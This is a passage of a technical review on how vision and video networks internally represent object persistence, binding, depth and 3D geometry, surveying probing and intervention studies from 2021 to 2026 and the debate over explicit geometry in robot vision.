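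V-JEPA 2 represented the ball's direction across many units. Each responded most strongly to one direction, and together they covered the full circle, much like neurons in the visual cortex. Joseph and colleagues removed one probe's axis after another and needed about 40 to 50 removals before new probes failed to read the direction. Editing the activity along a single probe's axis left the represented direction more than 80 degrees off target, while editing along all the axes together brought it within half a degree. They measured this with probes, so the experiment shows how to rewrite the direction information, but not that V-JEPA 2 would then predict a different path for the ball.

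The activity that encoded direction also overlapped very little with the activity that distinguished possible from impossible events. A physics engine would use one velocity variable for both. But both abilities depended on attention between nearby patches and frames. Suppressing attention between neighbouring frames in the layers around the jump reduced accuracy on possible and impossible videos from 78.3% to 51.9%, but reduced accuracy at recognising ImageNet photographs only from 33.7% to 30.3%.

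These probes may partly detect something more general than physics. Detection of shuffled video emerged at about the same depth, and *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) warns that benchmark scores alone don't fully separate physical knowledge from a general sensitivity to time. Models also seem to differ in how many directions they use to encode the information. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) reports that removing two or three directions from a version of VideoMAE brought its probe's accuracy close to chance, whereas Joseph and colleagues had to remove about 20 for the same distinction. The first probe was less accurate before the removal, peaking at 70.1%, so removing fewer directions may have been enough.

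Video generators contain similar information. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied three diffusion models, which create video by gradually removing noise. They ran this process backwards, from existing videos to noise, and probed the models' internal activity along the way. For one model, WAN, the probes distinguished possible from impossible videos with 81% accuracy on average across IntPhys and InfLevel, compared with 71% for a V-JEPA 2 model. Probes on the compressed video that entered WAN's network reached only 50%, so the network's processing had made the information accessible.

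Esmati and colleagues also added noise to one block of layers at a time while the models generated videos, then used their probes to judge how plausible the results were. The probes were most accurate on the middle and later blocks, but in WAN, noise reduced plausibility most when added to the early blocks, so probe accuracy would have been a poor guide to where to intervene.

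## Objects found inside networks that have no object module, 2021 to 2026

V-JEPA's surprise scores suggest that a network without an object module can learn that objects persist, but they don't show whether it represents different objects separately. Researchers have studied that question more closely in vision transformers that were trained on still images and also have no slots.

### DINO's attention maps

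Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, introduced DINO, a method for training a network on photographs without labels. It uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. Both receive altered crops of the same photograph and output probabilities for a long list of unnamed categories. The student learns to match the teacher by minimising

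loss = −Σₖ teacherₖ · log studentₖ

The teacher receives only large crops, while the student also receives small ones. A student given a crop of a dog's ear therefore has to match the output of a teacher given most of the dog. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's.

Caron and colleagues then mapped the attention of the last layer's class token, which summarises the image. The maps often followed the outlines of objects. To measure this, they kept the patches that received the top 60% of the attention and compared them with hand-drawn outlines in PASCAL VOC. The overlap, as a share of the combined area, was 45.9% for DINO, 27.3% for a network trained with labels and 22.0% for an untrained one. All three had the same architecture, so the differences came from training. These figures are for each network's best attention head, which someone without the outlines could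 not identify.

An attention map can follow an outline without separating individual objects. If two dogs stand side by side, an attention head that highlights the most noticeable region will cover both, and the map will look like a good segmentation. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that vision models often attend only to the most salient regions and that transformers tend to group patches by simple visual similarity. Binding also requires information about which patches belong to the same dog.

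### A probe for pairs of patches

Li and colleagues looked for this information by training probes on pairs of patches. Each probe takes the vectors x and y of two patches from one image and outputs the probability that they belong to the same object. The three main versions are

linear: σ(Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ + b)

diagonal quadratic: σ(Σᵢ wᵢxᵢyᵢ + b)

full quadratic: σ(Σᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxᵢyⱼ + b)

where σ turns a score into a probability.

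A linear probe is badly suited to comparing patches. Suppose one entry of every vector is +1 for patches of a cube and −1 for patches of a ball. Adding the entries for two patches gives 2 for two cube patches, −2 for two ball patches, and 0 for one of each. No single threshold separates 2 and −2 from 0. Multiplying the entries instead gives 1 for two patches of the same object and −1 for patches of different objects. The diagonal probe multiplies only matching entries, whereas the full probe can multiply any entry of x by any entry of y.

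An attention score has the same form as the full quadratic probe. Every entry of a query or key is a weighted sum of a patch's entries, so the dot product of a query and a key expands into the same double sum with a different matrix. If one layer encodes binding in this way, attention in the next layer can use that information directly.

The probes learned from ADE20K, a collection of photographs with every object labelled. Always answering "different objects" would be right for 72.6% of the pairs. On DINOv2-Large, the full quadratic probe reached 90.2% about three quarters of the way through the network. From the middle layers onwards it beat the linear and diagonal versions, so the information is spread over many entries. It also beat a probe that first named each patch's class and then compared the names. The same kind of probe reached 84.2% on a transformer trained with ImageNet labels,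 82.9% on CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, and 76.3% on MAE, a masked autoencoder trained to fill in the pixels of hidden patches. A single threshold on the distance between two patches' vectors scored 77.2%, about 13 points below the DINOv2 probe and slightly above the MAE probe, so the MAE result is very weak.

Li and colleagues also made a picture containing two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the middle layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe could tell the identical cars apart, but towards the end of the network it increasingly treated all the cars as one object. Only position can separate identical patches, and probes for a patch's coordinates became noticeably less accurate around layer 21. This fits the idea that the network discards precise positions after using them.

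### Removing the binding information

To test whether DINOv2 uses this information, Li and colleagues took the part of each patch vector that the probe relies on and shuffled it among the image's patches. They then retrained simple decoders to label the image's regions from the altered vectors. The score for labelling regions by category fell from 44.1% to 39.2%, and the score for separating individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. DINO's training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. When they instead moved that part of each patch vector to the average for the patch's true object, the score for separating individual objects rose to 37.0%.

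The shuffled activity evidently contained something useful, but it may have contained more than binding, because the method assumes that a patch vector splits cleanly into feature and binding parts. Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance. The evidence that attention relies on the signal is also weak. In the two-car picture, attention weights correlated with the probe's scores at 0.16 and 0.20 in two middle layers, so the scores explained at most 4% of the variation in attention.

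### Pairs that differ only in the individual

*Objects as Addresses* (Sabri and colleagues, November 2026) reconstructed this experiment's procedure and found that only 1.0% of the pairs came from two individuals of the same category. On the other pairs, a probe could do well without telling similar individuals apart. It could use category, as when one patch shows a dog and the other a sofa, or distance, since neighbouring patches usually belong to the same object.

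Sabri and colleagues designed a test that removes both cues. If two patches of zebra A lie three rows and one column apart, the test matches them with a patch of zebra A and a patch of zebra B in the same photograph, separated by the same offset in the same direction. The score is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen same-animal pair ranks above a randomly chosen different-animal pair, so guessing gives 0.5. Ranking pairs by distance alone scored 0.79 before the offsets were matched and fell to chance afterwards.

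They applied the test to eight transformers trained in different ways. Comparing whole patch vectors gave an AUC of 0.55 to 0.63, while the best comparisons of queries, keys or attention weights inside selected heads gave 0.62 to 0.81. In those heads, the values were better at distinguishing categories. Information about individual objects was therefore clearer in where patches attend than in the values they receive.

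For each patch, the researchers summarised this with an attention address:

addressᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼpⱼ

Here pⱼ is the row and column of patch j, and Aᵢⱼ is the share of patch i's attention that goes to patch j. If a patch gives 0.6 of its attention to row 5, column 3 and 0.4 to row 5, column 8, its address is row 5, column 5. Because the address is an average, it can fall on a place the patch hardly attends to.

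In one head in layer 10 of a 12-layer DINOv2, patches of the same individual tended to share an address, and addresses separated individuals with an AUC of 0.87. The AUC fell to about 0.52 when the researchers instead used attention from a different photograph or a simple rule that gives nearby patches more weight. Parts that looked different also shared addresses. In photographs of several people, using addresses to tell whether a head and torso belonged to the same person gave an AUC of 0.935, compared with 0.651 for whole patch vectors.

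The researchers then pasted identical copies of a zebra into natural scenes. The two copies had separate addresses in all nine combinations of zebra and background, so addresses did not depend only on appearance. Moving one copy shifted its address by 4.7 patches on average and the other copy's by 1.0. Li and colleagues' probe could no longer distinguish identical objects near the end of the network, but this head still separated them. Evidently, a probe trained on whole patch vectors can miss a distinction that is still available within one head.

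### How a query selects a region

Part of the explanation lies in the keys. When Sabri and colleagues averaged the keys at each grid position over many photographs, a quadratic function of row r and column c captured 91% of the variation between positions. Multiplying a query by this smooth pattern gives every location a score:

F(r, c) = αr + βc + γr² + δc² + εrc

The query alone determines the five coefficients, which the researchers call its spatial request. In a single row, ignoring the scaling of the coordinates, a query with β = 6 and δ = −1 gives column c the score 6c − c², which is highest at column 3. With β = 16, the highest score is at column 8. A zebra's head and leg can look quite different but have queries with similar coefficients, which direct their attention to the same region. Destinations calculated from the coefficients explained 62% of the variation in actual addresses.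 The rest depends largely on the contents of the particular image.

To test whether the coefficients control attention, the researchers took a patch on person A in each of 215 photographs and made the smallest change to its query that would give it the spatial request of a patch on person B. The patch's attention to B minus its attention to A rose from −0.50 to +0.22. After random changes of the same size that left the request unaltered, the difference was −0.49. The swap also reversed which person the selected head attended to more in six of the other seven transformers. However, the heads they checked in DINOv2's last two layers still attended more to person A, so the edit did not reassign the patch to another person throughout the network.

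Sabri and colleagues grouped patches with similar spatial requests in 1,587 photographs containing repeated objects. This grouping had an adjusted Rand index, the usual score for slot models, of 0.615. The same method scored 0.289 on DINOv2's final-layer vectors, which tend to merge objects of the same category. The slot model SPOT scored 0.356, but it uses features from the older DINO. Spatial requests from DINO scored 0.398, so their lead over SPOT is much smaller in this fairer comparison. Across 5,000 ordinary photographs, SPOT produced better object masks, but spatial requests separated individual objects better. Grouping by spatial requests also split the background into fragments and gave objects imperfect boundaries.

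### Heads that follow contours

A late head can direct one zebra's patches to a common region only if earlier layers supply information about which patches go together. A contour that continues from one patch to the next is an obvious clue. Kellman and Spelke found that four-month-olds did not use the aligned edges of a stationary rod. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) tested whether vision transformers use such alignment.

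Researchers trained same-object probes on pictures of two identical blobs placed close together. They then broke the contours by rotating individual patches or shuffling them within the area the blobs covered. On DINOv2, the probe's best accuracy was 98.7% with intact blobs and 87.2% with scrambled ones. Always giving the more common answer would score about 50%. The gap between intact and scrambled blobs was 6 to 12 points on the other networks. Continuous contours therefore helped, but cues such as proximity accounted for most of the probes' success.

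Tartaglini and Lepori looked for the attention heads responsible by sliding one patch of a blob's edge in and out of line with its neighbours. Some heads, mostly in the first four layers, gave the patch far more attention when the edge lined up than when the researchers rotated the patch to break the line. Heads that did this for blobs tended to do it for open curves and photographed objects too. Disabling the five most sensitive heads usually reduced the probe's performance more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones in at least one layer of each network. The researchers call this result somewhat preliminary, partly because their rule for choosing heads was crude and the random heads they used for comparison may have included others that follow contours.

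### Training objective and architecture

Li and colleagues took MAE's low score as evidence that binding comes from particular training objectives and not from the architecture. Patches and attention make binding possible, but there is good evidence that the network has to learn it. The networks have very similar architectures, and when Sabri and colleagues repeated their analysis on an untrained transformer, the spatial requests separated individuals with an AUC of only 0.52.

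The first half is much less secure, because MAE does well on other tests:

| Training | Li and colleagues: any pair of patches | Tartaglini and Lepori: identical blobs | Sabri and colleagues: same category, matched offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.2% | 98.7% | 0.738 |
| ImageNet labels | 84.2% | 95.5% | 0.609 |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 91.3% | 0.746 |
| MAE | 76.3% | 99.0% | 0.765 |

The first two columns show accuracy and the last shows AUC. Li and colleagues used large versions of the networks, while the other columns are for smaller ones, so model size may explain some of the differences. A more likely reason for the reversal is that knowing categories helps with most of the original pairs. Training a network to fill in pixels does less to teach it that two patches both show a dog than training it to match captions or labels does, but it can still teach the network which patches continue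 the same surface.

The training objective affects what can be found in a network and where. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) explains that DINOv2 adds a second task to DINO's, in which the student must match the teacher's vectors for patches hidden from the student. This trains individual patches as well as the summary of the whole image. Grouping by spatial request did worse than grouping final-layer vectors in only one of the networks Sabri and colleagues tested, the one trained with ImageNet labels, which identify a whole photograph.

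### How much binding information survives

A same-object probe tests whether patches belong together. A person or another program may also need to know which features belong together. A list containing "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" describes a red square beside a blue circle and a blue square beside a red circle equally well. If the two scenes are equally likely, knowing which is present is worth one bit of information, and the list provides none of it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, generalise this as

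binding information = H(O) − H(O | Z)

where O records which objects are present, Z is the network's representation, and H is uncertainty in bits. They estimated the second term from the errors of a trained probe. An imperfect probe overestimates the remaining uncertainty, so the method tends to understate how much information is there.

The test pictures each contained 18 shapes, drawn from eight colours and eight kinds of shape. Identifying the objects in a picture required 39.9 bits of information. The best probe recovered 19.4 bits (48.5%) from DINOv2-Large's class token, although it could read the colours and shapes themselves quite accurately. Another probe recovered 36.8 bits (92.2%) from the full set of patch vectors. A linear probe recovered only 5.7 bits from the class token, so someone who used only that probe would have concluded that the token contained almost no binding information.

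Objects are therefore hard to recover from the compact summary. The successful probe on the patches first used labels for all the objects in the training pictures to learn where to attend for each possible object. Overlap makes binding harder to recover. Huang and colleagues tested this in simulated scenes, using the class token together with an average of the patch vectors. When they lowered the camera so that objects hid more of one another, the share of binding information they could recover beyond what the features alone provided fell from 58.7% to 45.0%.

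### Spatial identifiers in vision-language models

A vision-language model passes patch vectors to a language model, which answers questions about the image in words. To say whether a dog is left of a cat, it has to connect the word "dog" with the right part of the picture. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, looked for this connection by placing an object in each cell of a 4 by 4 grid and recording the model's activity at the word that names it:

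identifier(i, j) = activity(i, j) − average activity over all cells

The subtraction removes most of what the model represents about the object itself. Averaging the results over many objects gives one vector for each location, which the researchers call a spatial ID.

They then changed the spatial IDs at objects' names while 11 models answered questions about real photographs. A median of about 64% of left-or-right answers reversed. Random vectors of the same size reversed 29.5%, so simply disturbing the activity accounts for a good part of the effect. The remaining difference is evidence that the models use spatial IDs to answer.

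Spatial IDs also helped locate the source of errors. When two of the models, LLaVA and Llama, gave wrong answers, the spatial IDs often put the objects in the wrong order, so the language part of the model was working from incorrect positions. Further tests, which blurred parts of the photographs, pointed to poor object detection in LLaVA's vision network. In Llama, they pointed to a later failure, when position information passes from the patches to the words. Kang and colleagues call these diagnoses preliminary, but test scores alone could not have suggested them.

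Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found a related process in another model, Qwen2-VL. When the model describes an object, one set of attention heads computes the object's position, and another set then uses that position to retrieve its colour and shape from the matching patches. Swapping the position information in two objects' keys was 93% to 99% effective at making the model report the other object's colour.

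The position signal was weaker in pictures where many objects shared colours and shapes, and the model made more mistakes there. With 16 objects, its accuracy was 79% when the objects had distinct features and 59% when they shared features. Replacing the weak signal with an average from the easier pictures raised accuracy to 70%. Weak position information therefore caused some of the errors, but about half of the gap remained.

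Both studies suggest that these models tell objects apart largely by location, as the zebra experiment suggests for DINOv2. Xu and Carey's ten-month-olds also relied mainly on location and motion. The models' spatial IDs are limited because they describe a flat picture. In LLaVA, moving an object's spatial ID up or down also changed the model's answers about which object was in front.

### Labels, controls and a search over heads

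Locating the objects in these networks takes a lot of work. Li and colleagues needed labelled objects to train their probe. Sabri and colleagues calculated spatial requests without labels, but they used labelled objects in 102 photographs to choose one of DINOv2's 144 heads. They chose the same head in all 1,000 random divisions of the photographs. For the network trained with ImageNet labels, the selected head came up in only 8% of divisions. The search has to start again for every new network.

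A poorly controlled search can also select the wrong head. With pairs like those of Li and colleagues, the selection procedure picked a head whose keys responded to two separate buses at once. Another head's score fell from 0.82 to 0.63 when the researchers matched the offsets, because the head had mostly been detecting nearness. Without that control, an engineer could easily have reported that this head represents individual objects.

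Once found, a spatial request is unusually easy to understand because its five numbers, unlike those in a slot, have a known effect on where a patch attends. But they do not specify what the object is or where its edges are, and they leave 38% of the variation in addresses unexplained. Other heads may separately encode which person a patch belongs to, as the heads in the last two layers seemed to do after the edit.

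The evidence that models use the object information found inside them is strongest for the vision-language models, where changing the position signal changed the models' answers. Sabri and colleagues redirected attention in DINOv2 but did not test whether a robot or program relying on the network would then confuse the two people.

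## Depth and layout inside networks, and the dispute over built-in 3D geometry, 2023 to 2026

The spatial IDs in vision-language models mark places in a flat picture. A robot reaching for the red cube must also work out how far away it is and where it would appear from another angle. Engineers have long written programs that compute this as explicit geometry, in numbers with a defined meaning. Since 2023, researchers have found much of this information inside networks that never output it, and by 2026 some of them expected explicit geometry to disappear from robot vision.

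### Geometry that a person can measure

A camera pose gives a camera's position and direction, and a depth map gives the distance to whatever each pixel shows. Radiance fields and Gaussian splats describe whole scenes. A radiance field is a function that gives the colour and density at any point in space. Gaussian splats are fuzzy ellipsoids, often millions of them, each with a position, shape, opacity and colour. A program can render either format from a viewpoint that no camera occupied, so a person can move through the model's reconstruction of the scene and look for mistakes.

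A person can also measure it. If a pixel lies u pixels to the right of the image centre, at depth Z, and the camera's focal length is f pixels, the point's sideways position is

X = uZ / f

Suppose the focal length f is 500 pixels and both objects are 2 metres deep, with the cube 200 pixels to the right of the centre and the ball 100 pixels to the left. The cube is then 0.8 metres to the right and the ball 0.4 metres to the left, so they are 1.2 metres apart, which can be checked with a tape measure. But ordinary splats aren't labelled by object, so explicit geometry alone doesn't show which splats make up the cube.

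The blog post *Robotic foundation models will absorb Gaussian splats, not kill them* illustrates the alternative with a falling apple. A simulator has gravitational acceleration, 9.8 m/s², written into it. A video model trained on enough falling apples can show one falling correctly, even though that number appears nowhere in it. Spatial layout can be implicit in the same way.

### Moving an object inside an image generator

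Stable Diffusion generates pictures by removing noise in steps, and its first version trained without any depth information. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, generated pictures with it and used two other networks to estimate each picture's depth and outline its main object. They then trained linear probes to recover both from Stable Diffusion's attention layers. For outlines A and B, they measured overlap as

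Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

At the last of 15 steps, the average overlap was 0.85, compared with at most 0.30 for a randomised copy of the network. The depth error was 0.47, compared with at least 0.95 for the copy. The probes did almost as well at step five, when the picture still looked like noise to a person. A dedicated depth network, given the same unfinished pictures, failed until about step 11.

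Chen and colleagues then tested whether the generator used this information. In pictures 512 pixels wide, they shifted an object's outline by 90 to 120 pixels in each direction and altered the generator's activity during the first five steps until the probe read out the shifted outline. The median overlap between the object and the requested outline was 0.69 in the resulting pictures, compared with 0.46 in the unedited ones. Similar edits to depth reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63. Random changes to the activity would be unlikely to put an object in a requested place, so this is good evidence that the generator relies on the layout the probes found.

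However, these experiments examined only relative depth from a single viewpoint. A network could represent which parts of a picture are near and which are far without representing the objects in it as solids that look different from behind.

### Good surfaces, poor matches between views

El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, tested these two abilities separately. For the first, they trained probes to read depth and surface orientation from the frozen features of many networks. The probes were small convolutional networks that read several layers, because the researchers saw no reason to assume that networks encode 3D properties linearly. On indoor scenes, the probe on DINOv2 put 93.4% of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of their true depth. The figure was 67.9% for MAE and 52.1% for CLIP, whose features seemed to support only rough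 rules, such as that the floor at the bottom of a picture is close. MiDaS was trained on depth itself but reached only 78.7%, perhaps because part of its computation happens in an output stage that the probes did not read.

Architecture also affected how easily depth could be read out, but neither transformers nor convolutional networks were consistently better. Replacing the transformer in a version of CLIP with a convolutional network raised the depth score from 52.5% to 78.1%. Among networks trained on category labels, a convolutional network scored 80.2% and a transformer 86.9%, so convolution may have lowered the score with that kind of training.

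To test the second ability, El Banani and colleagues took two views of the same scene and matched each patch in one to the patch with the most similar vector in the other. With Stable Diffusion's features, 66.4% of matches were correct when the views differed by less than 15 degrees, but only 8.4% when they differed by more than 60. No network exceeded 14.3% at the larger angles, whichever layer the researchers used. Wide angles are harder for any method, but Stable Diffusion's features also tended to match the chair leg on the right of one picture with the leg on the right of the other, even when the chair had turned, because they encoded "chair leg" and "right side of the picture" but not which leg it was.

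Decoding an excellent depth map from each picture therefore does not show that the network connects the two pictures. The matching test can also miss information because it compares whole vectors. The zebra experiments found information about individuals in single attention heads that whole vectors mostly obscured. Rankings also change with the property tested. In *ImageNet3D* (2024), which used linear probes to read the orientation of objects, DINOv2 again came first, but MAE came second.

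### Video models and the arrangement of a scene

A video model processes several views together and so can relate them, unlike a network that processes images one at a time. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) froze several video models and trained a four-layer transformer on top of each to output depth, camera poses and 3D points from four frames. The points had to be in the first frame's coordinate system, so predicting them accurately required relating the views. The researchers included DINOv2, which processes frames separately, to show how much the added transformer could do by itself. They also included Fast3R, which had already been trained to output 3D points. The table gives the average point error in arbitrary units (lower is better).

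| Frozen network | Videos circling an object | Larger scenes |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.559 | 2.814 |
| V-JEPA | 0.439 | 1.576 |
| WAN (14 billion weights) | 0.284 | 1.051 |
| Fast3R | 0.262 | 1.379 |

WAN, a video generator trained only on 2D video, came close to Fast3R on single objects and beat it on larger scenes. Fast3R's training data included the object videos but not the scenes. On the scenes, DINOv2 had a lower depth error than V-JEPA but almost twice the point error. As in the matching test, DINOv2 represented each view well but the relation between views poorly.

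Larger models did not always capture geometry better. Increasing WAN from 1.3 to 14 billion weights cut its point error by 23% in a smaller test, but a larger version of another generator, CogVideoX, did slightly worse than the small one. Huang and colleagues could not separate the effects of size and training data because they had to use models that others had already trained.

### Geometry in the targets

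Structure from motion, the classical way to reconstruct a scene, finds matching points in several photographs, solves equations for the cameras, and then adjusts the cameras and 3D points until they fit the photographs. Its designers know what each stage computes. *VGGT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces nearly all of this with one transformer of about 1.2 billion weights. The transformer takes from one to hundreds of images and usually runs in under a second. For each image, it outputs a depth map, a map of 3D points, features for tracking points, and nine numbers describing the camera (four for rotation, three for position and two for field of view).

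The architecture contains very little geometry. DINOv2 turns each image into patch vectors, and the network adds a camera token, an extra vector that collects information about that image's camera. Then 24 layers of attention within each image alternate with 24 layers of attention across all the images. The first image gets its own learned tokens, which mark it as the origin of the coordinate system. The geometry comes from the training targets:

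loss = camera error + depth error + point error + 0.05 × tracking error

VGGT is therefore a middle case. Its designers specified the form of its output but not how it should work out the layout of a room, and an engineer can read that output without training a probe. Depth and camera pose together determine the 3D points, which the network also outputs directly, so an engineer can check where the two sets of points disagree. Wang and colleagues found that the points calculated from depth and pose were more accurate.

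In *VGGT-Ω*, a successor to VGGT, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that error fell steadily as they increased the model from 0.2 billion to 10 billion weights and the training data from about 2,000 to 2 million image sequences. They also dropped the separate outputs for points and tracking, but still penalised errors in both during training. The model keeps a little convolution because a decoder without any did well on benchmarks but produced blocky depth maps, especially for distant things such as mountains.

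### How VGGT finds the cameras

Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, looked inside VGGT and two similar models for a rule that structure from motion uses explicitly. A point in one photograph could lie anywhere along a line of sight. Seen from a second camera, that line of sight is a line across the picture, and the matching point must be somewhere on it. If x₁ and x₂ are the two image positions, each with a 1 added as a third entry, the rule is

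x₂ᵀ F x₁ = 0

where F, the fundamental matrix, depends only on the cameras. For two identical cameras side by side and facing the same way, the rule reduces to the two points having the same height in both pictures. If the cube's corner is 120 pixels from the top on the left, it must be 120 pixels from the top on the right.

Small probes could recover F from VGGT's camera tokens, with a sharp improvement at layers 13 and 14. This is weak evidence, since VGGT is trained to output cameras, and two cameras determine F. The attention heads gave stronger evidence. From about layer 10, some heads matched patches across views, attending most from a patch in one view to the patch showing the same physical point in the other. Disabling four of these heads in a single layer made the predicted cameras much worse, while disabling random early or late layers made little difference. VGGT evidently finds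 matching points and uses them, much as the classical method does, although nobody programmed it to. Bratulić and colleagues caution that the same heads may also serve other functions.

Earlier layers seem to contribute to other parts of the geometry. *RegimeVGGT* (2026) probes the network layer by layer for depth, orientation and 3D points, subtracting the score that simple image cues achieve alone. Blocking early layers from exchanging information between images weakened these signals.

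VGGT can also infer matches for hidden parts of an image. When Bratulić and colleagues covered parts of one picture with white patches, about half of the attention heads that had found the correct match still pointed to the covered location. VGGT's camera estimates barely worsened, while two conventional methods did clearly worse. This makes VGGT robust, but its output does not show which matches were visible in the images and which were inferred.

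### Confident and wrong

VGGT can predict the wrong camera poses, and it attaches no uncertainty to them. In *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?*, Srinivasan and Nordström (2026) tested it on 903 deliberately difficult pairs of photographs in which people had marked matching points. They used VGGT's predicted cameras to draw the line on which each match should fall, and counted a pair as a failure if the median distance from the matches to their lines exceeded 50 pixels. VGGT failed on 34.9% of pairs. On one pair, an aerial and a ground view of the same gate, the error was 141 pixels, although VGGT's confidence in its 3D points was higher than on 74% of the pairs.

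VGGT's confidence in its points predicted these failures with an AUC of 79.7%, and a classifier trained on all of VGGT's outputs did no better. A linear probe on its internal features reached 93.5% on image categories that the probe had not been trained on. Among the half of the pairs where VGGT was most confident, the probe scored 90.0% and the confidence 69.9%. The signal that predicted failure emerged between layers 11 and 15, around the depth where F could be decoded. π³, a similar model, showed the same gap between the probe and the model's confidence.

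Inspecting only VGGT's explicit output would have missed many failures that the probe detected from the unlabelled features. But Srinivasan and Nordström needed that output to train the probe, because they defined failures by comparing the cameras VGGT outputs with points in real photographs.

### Sitzmann's essay and the replies

In early 2026, Vincent Sitzmann, who leads a group on scene representation at MIT, published an essay titled *The flavor of the bitter lesson for computer vision*. Sutton's original essay had described edges and "generalized cylinders" as early ideas in computer vision, and Sitzmann extends its argument to 3D reconstruction. He argues that the purpose of vision is action, and that a model trained from images to actions will learn whatever intermediate steps it needs. He regards reconstruction, segmentation, point tracking and camera poses as steps that people chose,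 and he expects models to learn to do without camera poses. Woods (2026), in *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, quotes his conclusion that "computer vision as we know it is about to go away".

Many researchers in the field found this plausible. One former junior labmate of Sitzmann's, who started out in radiance fields and wrote *Why I Don't Work on 3D Anymore*, had already left the subject. WAN learned a good deal of geometry from video alone, which also supports Sitzmann's view. But video models still lack the persistent record of a scene that an explicit map provides. In a Minecraft-like world generated by such a model, a player who turns away from a mountain and then back may find it changed or gone. Sitzmann calls this the "goldfish problem" and told Woods that solving it will take new architectures.

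Brown University's *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision*, a reply dated 25 February 2026, disputes the premise that vision exists for action. Engineers also use vision to measure parts, film-makers to create images, and scientists to analyse animal behaviour. The reply also rejects the description of 3D as hand-crafted. Distance and shape are physical quantities, and a point cloud is one way to record them, much as a CT scan records the inside of a body. On this view, learning from 3D data is learning from measurements, which is compatible with Sutton's advice. The reply adds that models may need fewer examples when they learn from such data, since VGGT and its predecessor trained on 8 to 20 million pairs of images and point clouds, while image generators train on billions of pictures. That comparison overstates the advantage of 3D data because VGGT starts from DINOv2,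 which was pretrained on ordinary images, and the reply acknowledges that this pretraining probably helps.

The blog post about Gaussian splats takes a middle position, predicting that running robots will stop using explicit geometry but training will still use it as a source of targets. VGGT-Ω already uses 3D points and tracks as training targets without outputting them at run time. Nothing is lost, because anyone can recompute the points from the depth and cameras it outputs. If a model stopped outputting depth and cameras too, a robot's engineer would have no predicted position for the cube to check against a tape measurement.

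### Adding a decoder afterwards

Checking a robot uses vision for something other than action, though the dispute has mostly been about capability. If Sitzmann is right, engineers who want explicit geometry will have to train a decoder to extract it from a finished model. Huang and colleagues have shown that this can work well, at least for WAN and four frames at a time. The decoder doesn't necessarily need 3D labels. *Feat2GS* (2024) turns a frozen network's features into Gaussian splats and scores them by rendering new views, with separate tests for shape and colour.

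A map restored by a decoder would be less trustworthy than one the robot depends on, because the decoder can supply geometry that the model lacks. The transformer added to DINOv2 must have done this to place four separate frames in one coordinate system. If a video model no longer represents the cube behind the camera, there is no cube to decode, but a decoder trained to produce complete rooms may still draw a plausible one.

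The robot may also act on something other than the depth map. *Robotic Manipulation is Vision-to-Geometry Mapping* (2026) describes a robot system built on VGGT's trained layers, and VGGT-Ω passes useful information to robot models through 16 unlabelled "scene tokens" per image. In either case, a correct depth map would not show that the robot's movements depend on it. To test that, an engineer would have to change the cube's position as represented in the model's activity, as in the Stable Diffusion experiment, and check whether the arm's movement changes to match.

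Huang and colleagues trained and scored their decoder using VGGT's output as the correct answer, which was reasonable for comparing models on ordinary videos. But a decoder trained this way could also learn VGGT's confident mistakes, and a test against VGGT would not reveal them. The decoder therefore needs to be tested on scenes measured independently, for example with a laser scanner.

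## Direct comparisons of how readable structured and unstructured models are, 2025 and 2026

No instrument can measure how readable a representation is in the way a laser scanner can check a decoded depth map. Most comparisons of slots with patches therefore feed the representation to a second neural network and treat that network's accuracy as a sign of how easy the representation is to use. A few researchers have tested people instead, but hardly any of those tests included a slot model.

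### A network as the reader

In the CLEVRTex tests by Kapl and colleagues, slots helped a two-layer reader much more than a five-layer one, so they seem to make information easier to extract without adding any. This is probably because a reader given patches has to group them by object before it can compare objects, and two layers provide little capacity for both. Slot Attention does the grouping beforehand, which helps less as the reader gets larger.

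When Kapl and colleagues sorted the patches into seven clusters with k-means and used the cluster centres, the small reader's scores fell by 16.5, 9.1 and 3.1 points. Some of the slot model's gain may come from extra training, because they had trained it, unlike k-means, on pictures from each simulated world.

One reader also received a list of every object's true properties, which is about as explicit as a representation can be. It answered nearly all the questions correctly after training on the most varied version of CLEVRTex, but struggled to reach 80% after training on the least varied one. Many errors on the hardest version could therefore come from the reader's own failure to generalise, so accuracy is only a rough guide to how explicit a representation is.

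Slots also reduced the computation needed. On the easiest version of Super-CLEVR, a set of simulated vehicles, the patch reader needed 1.5 times as much computation to match the slot reader's best score. It finished 3.5 points ahead with three times as much.

The pattern also holds for photographs. Karimi Mamaghan, Papa and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering*, trained 684 readers on 15 kinds of representation. On GQA, a collection of questions about real photographs, DINOv2's patches did worse than DINOSAURv2's slots when the reader had two layers. When it had 15 layers, the two scored about the same, at 51.3% and 51.1%. The researchers concluded that the patches contain the relevant information in a less explicit form.

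### Slots in a language model

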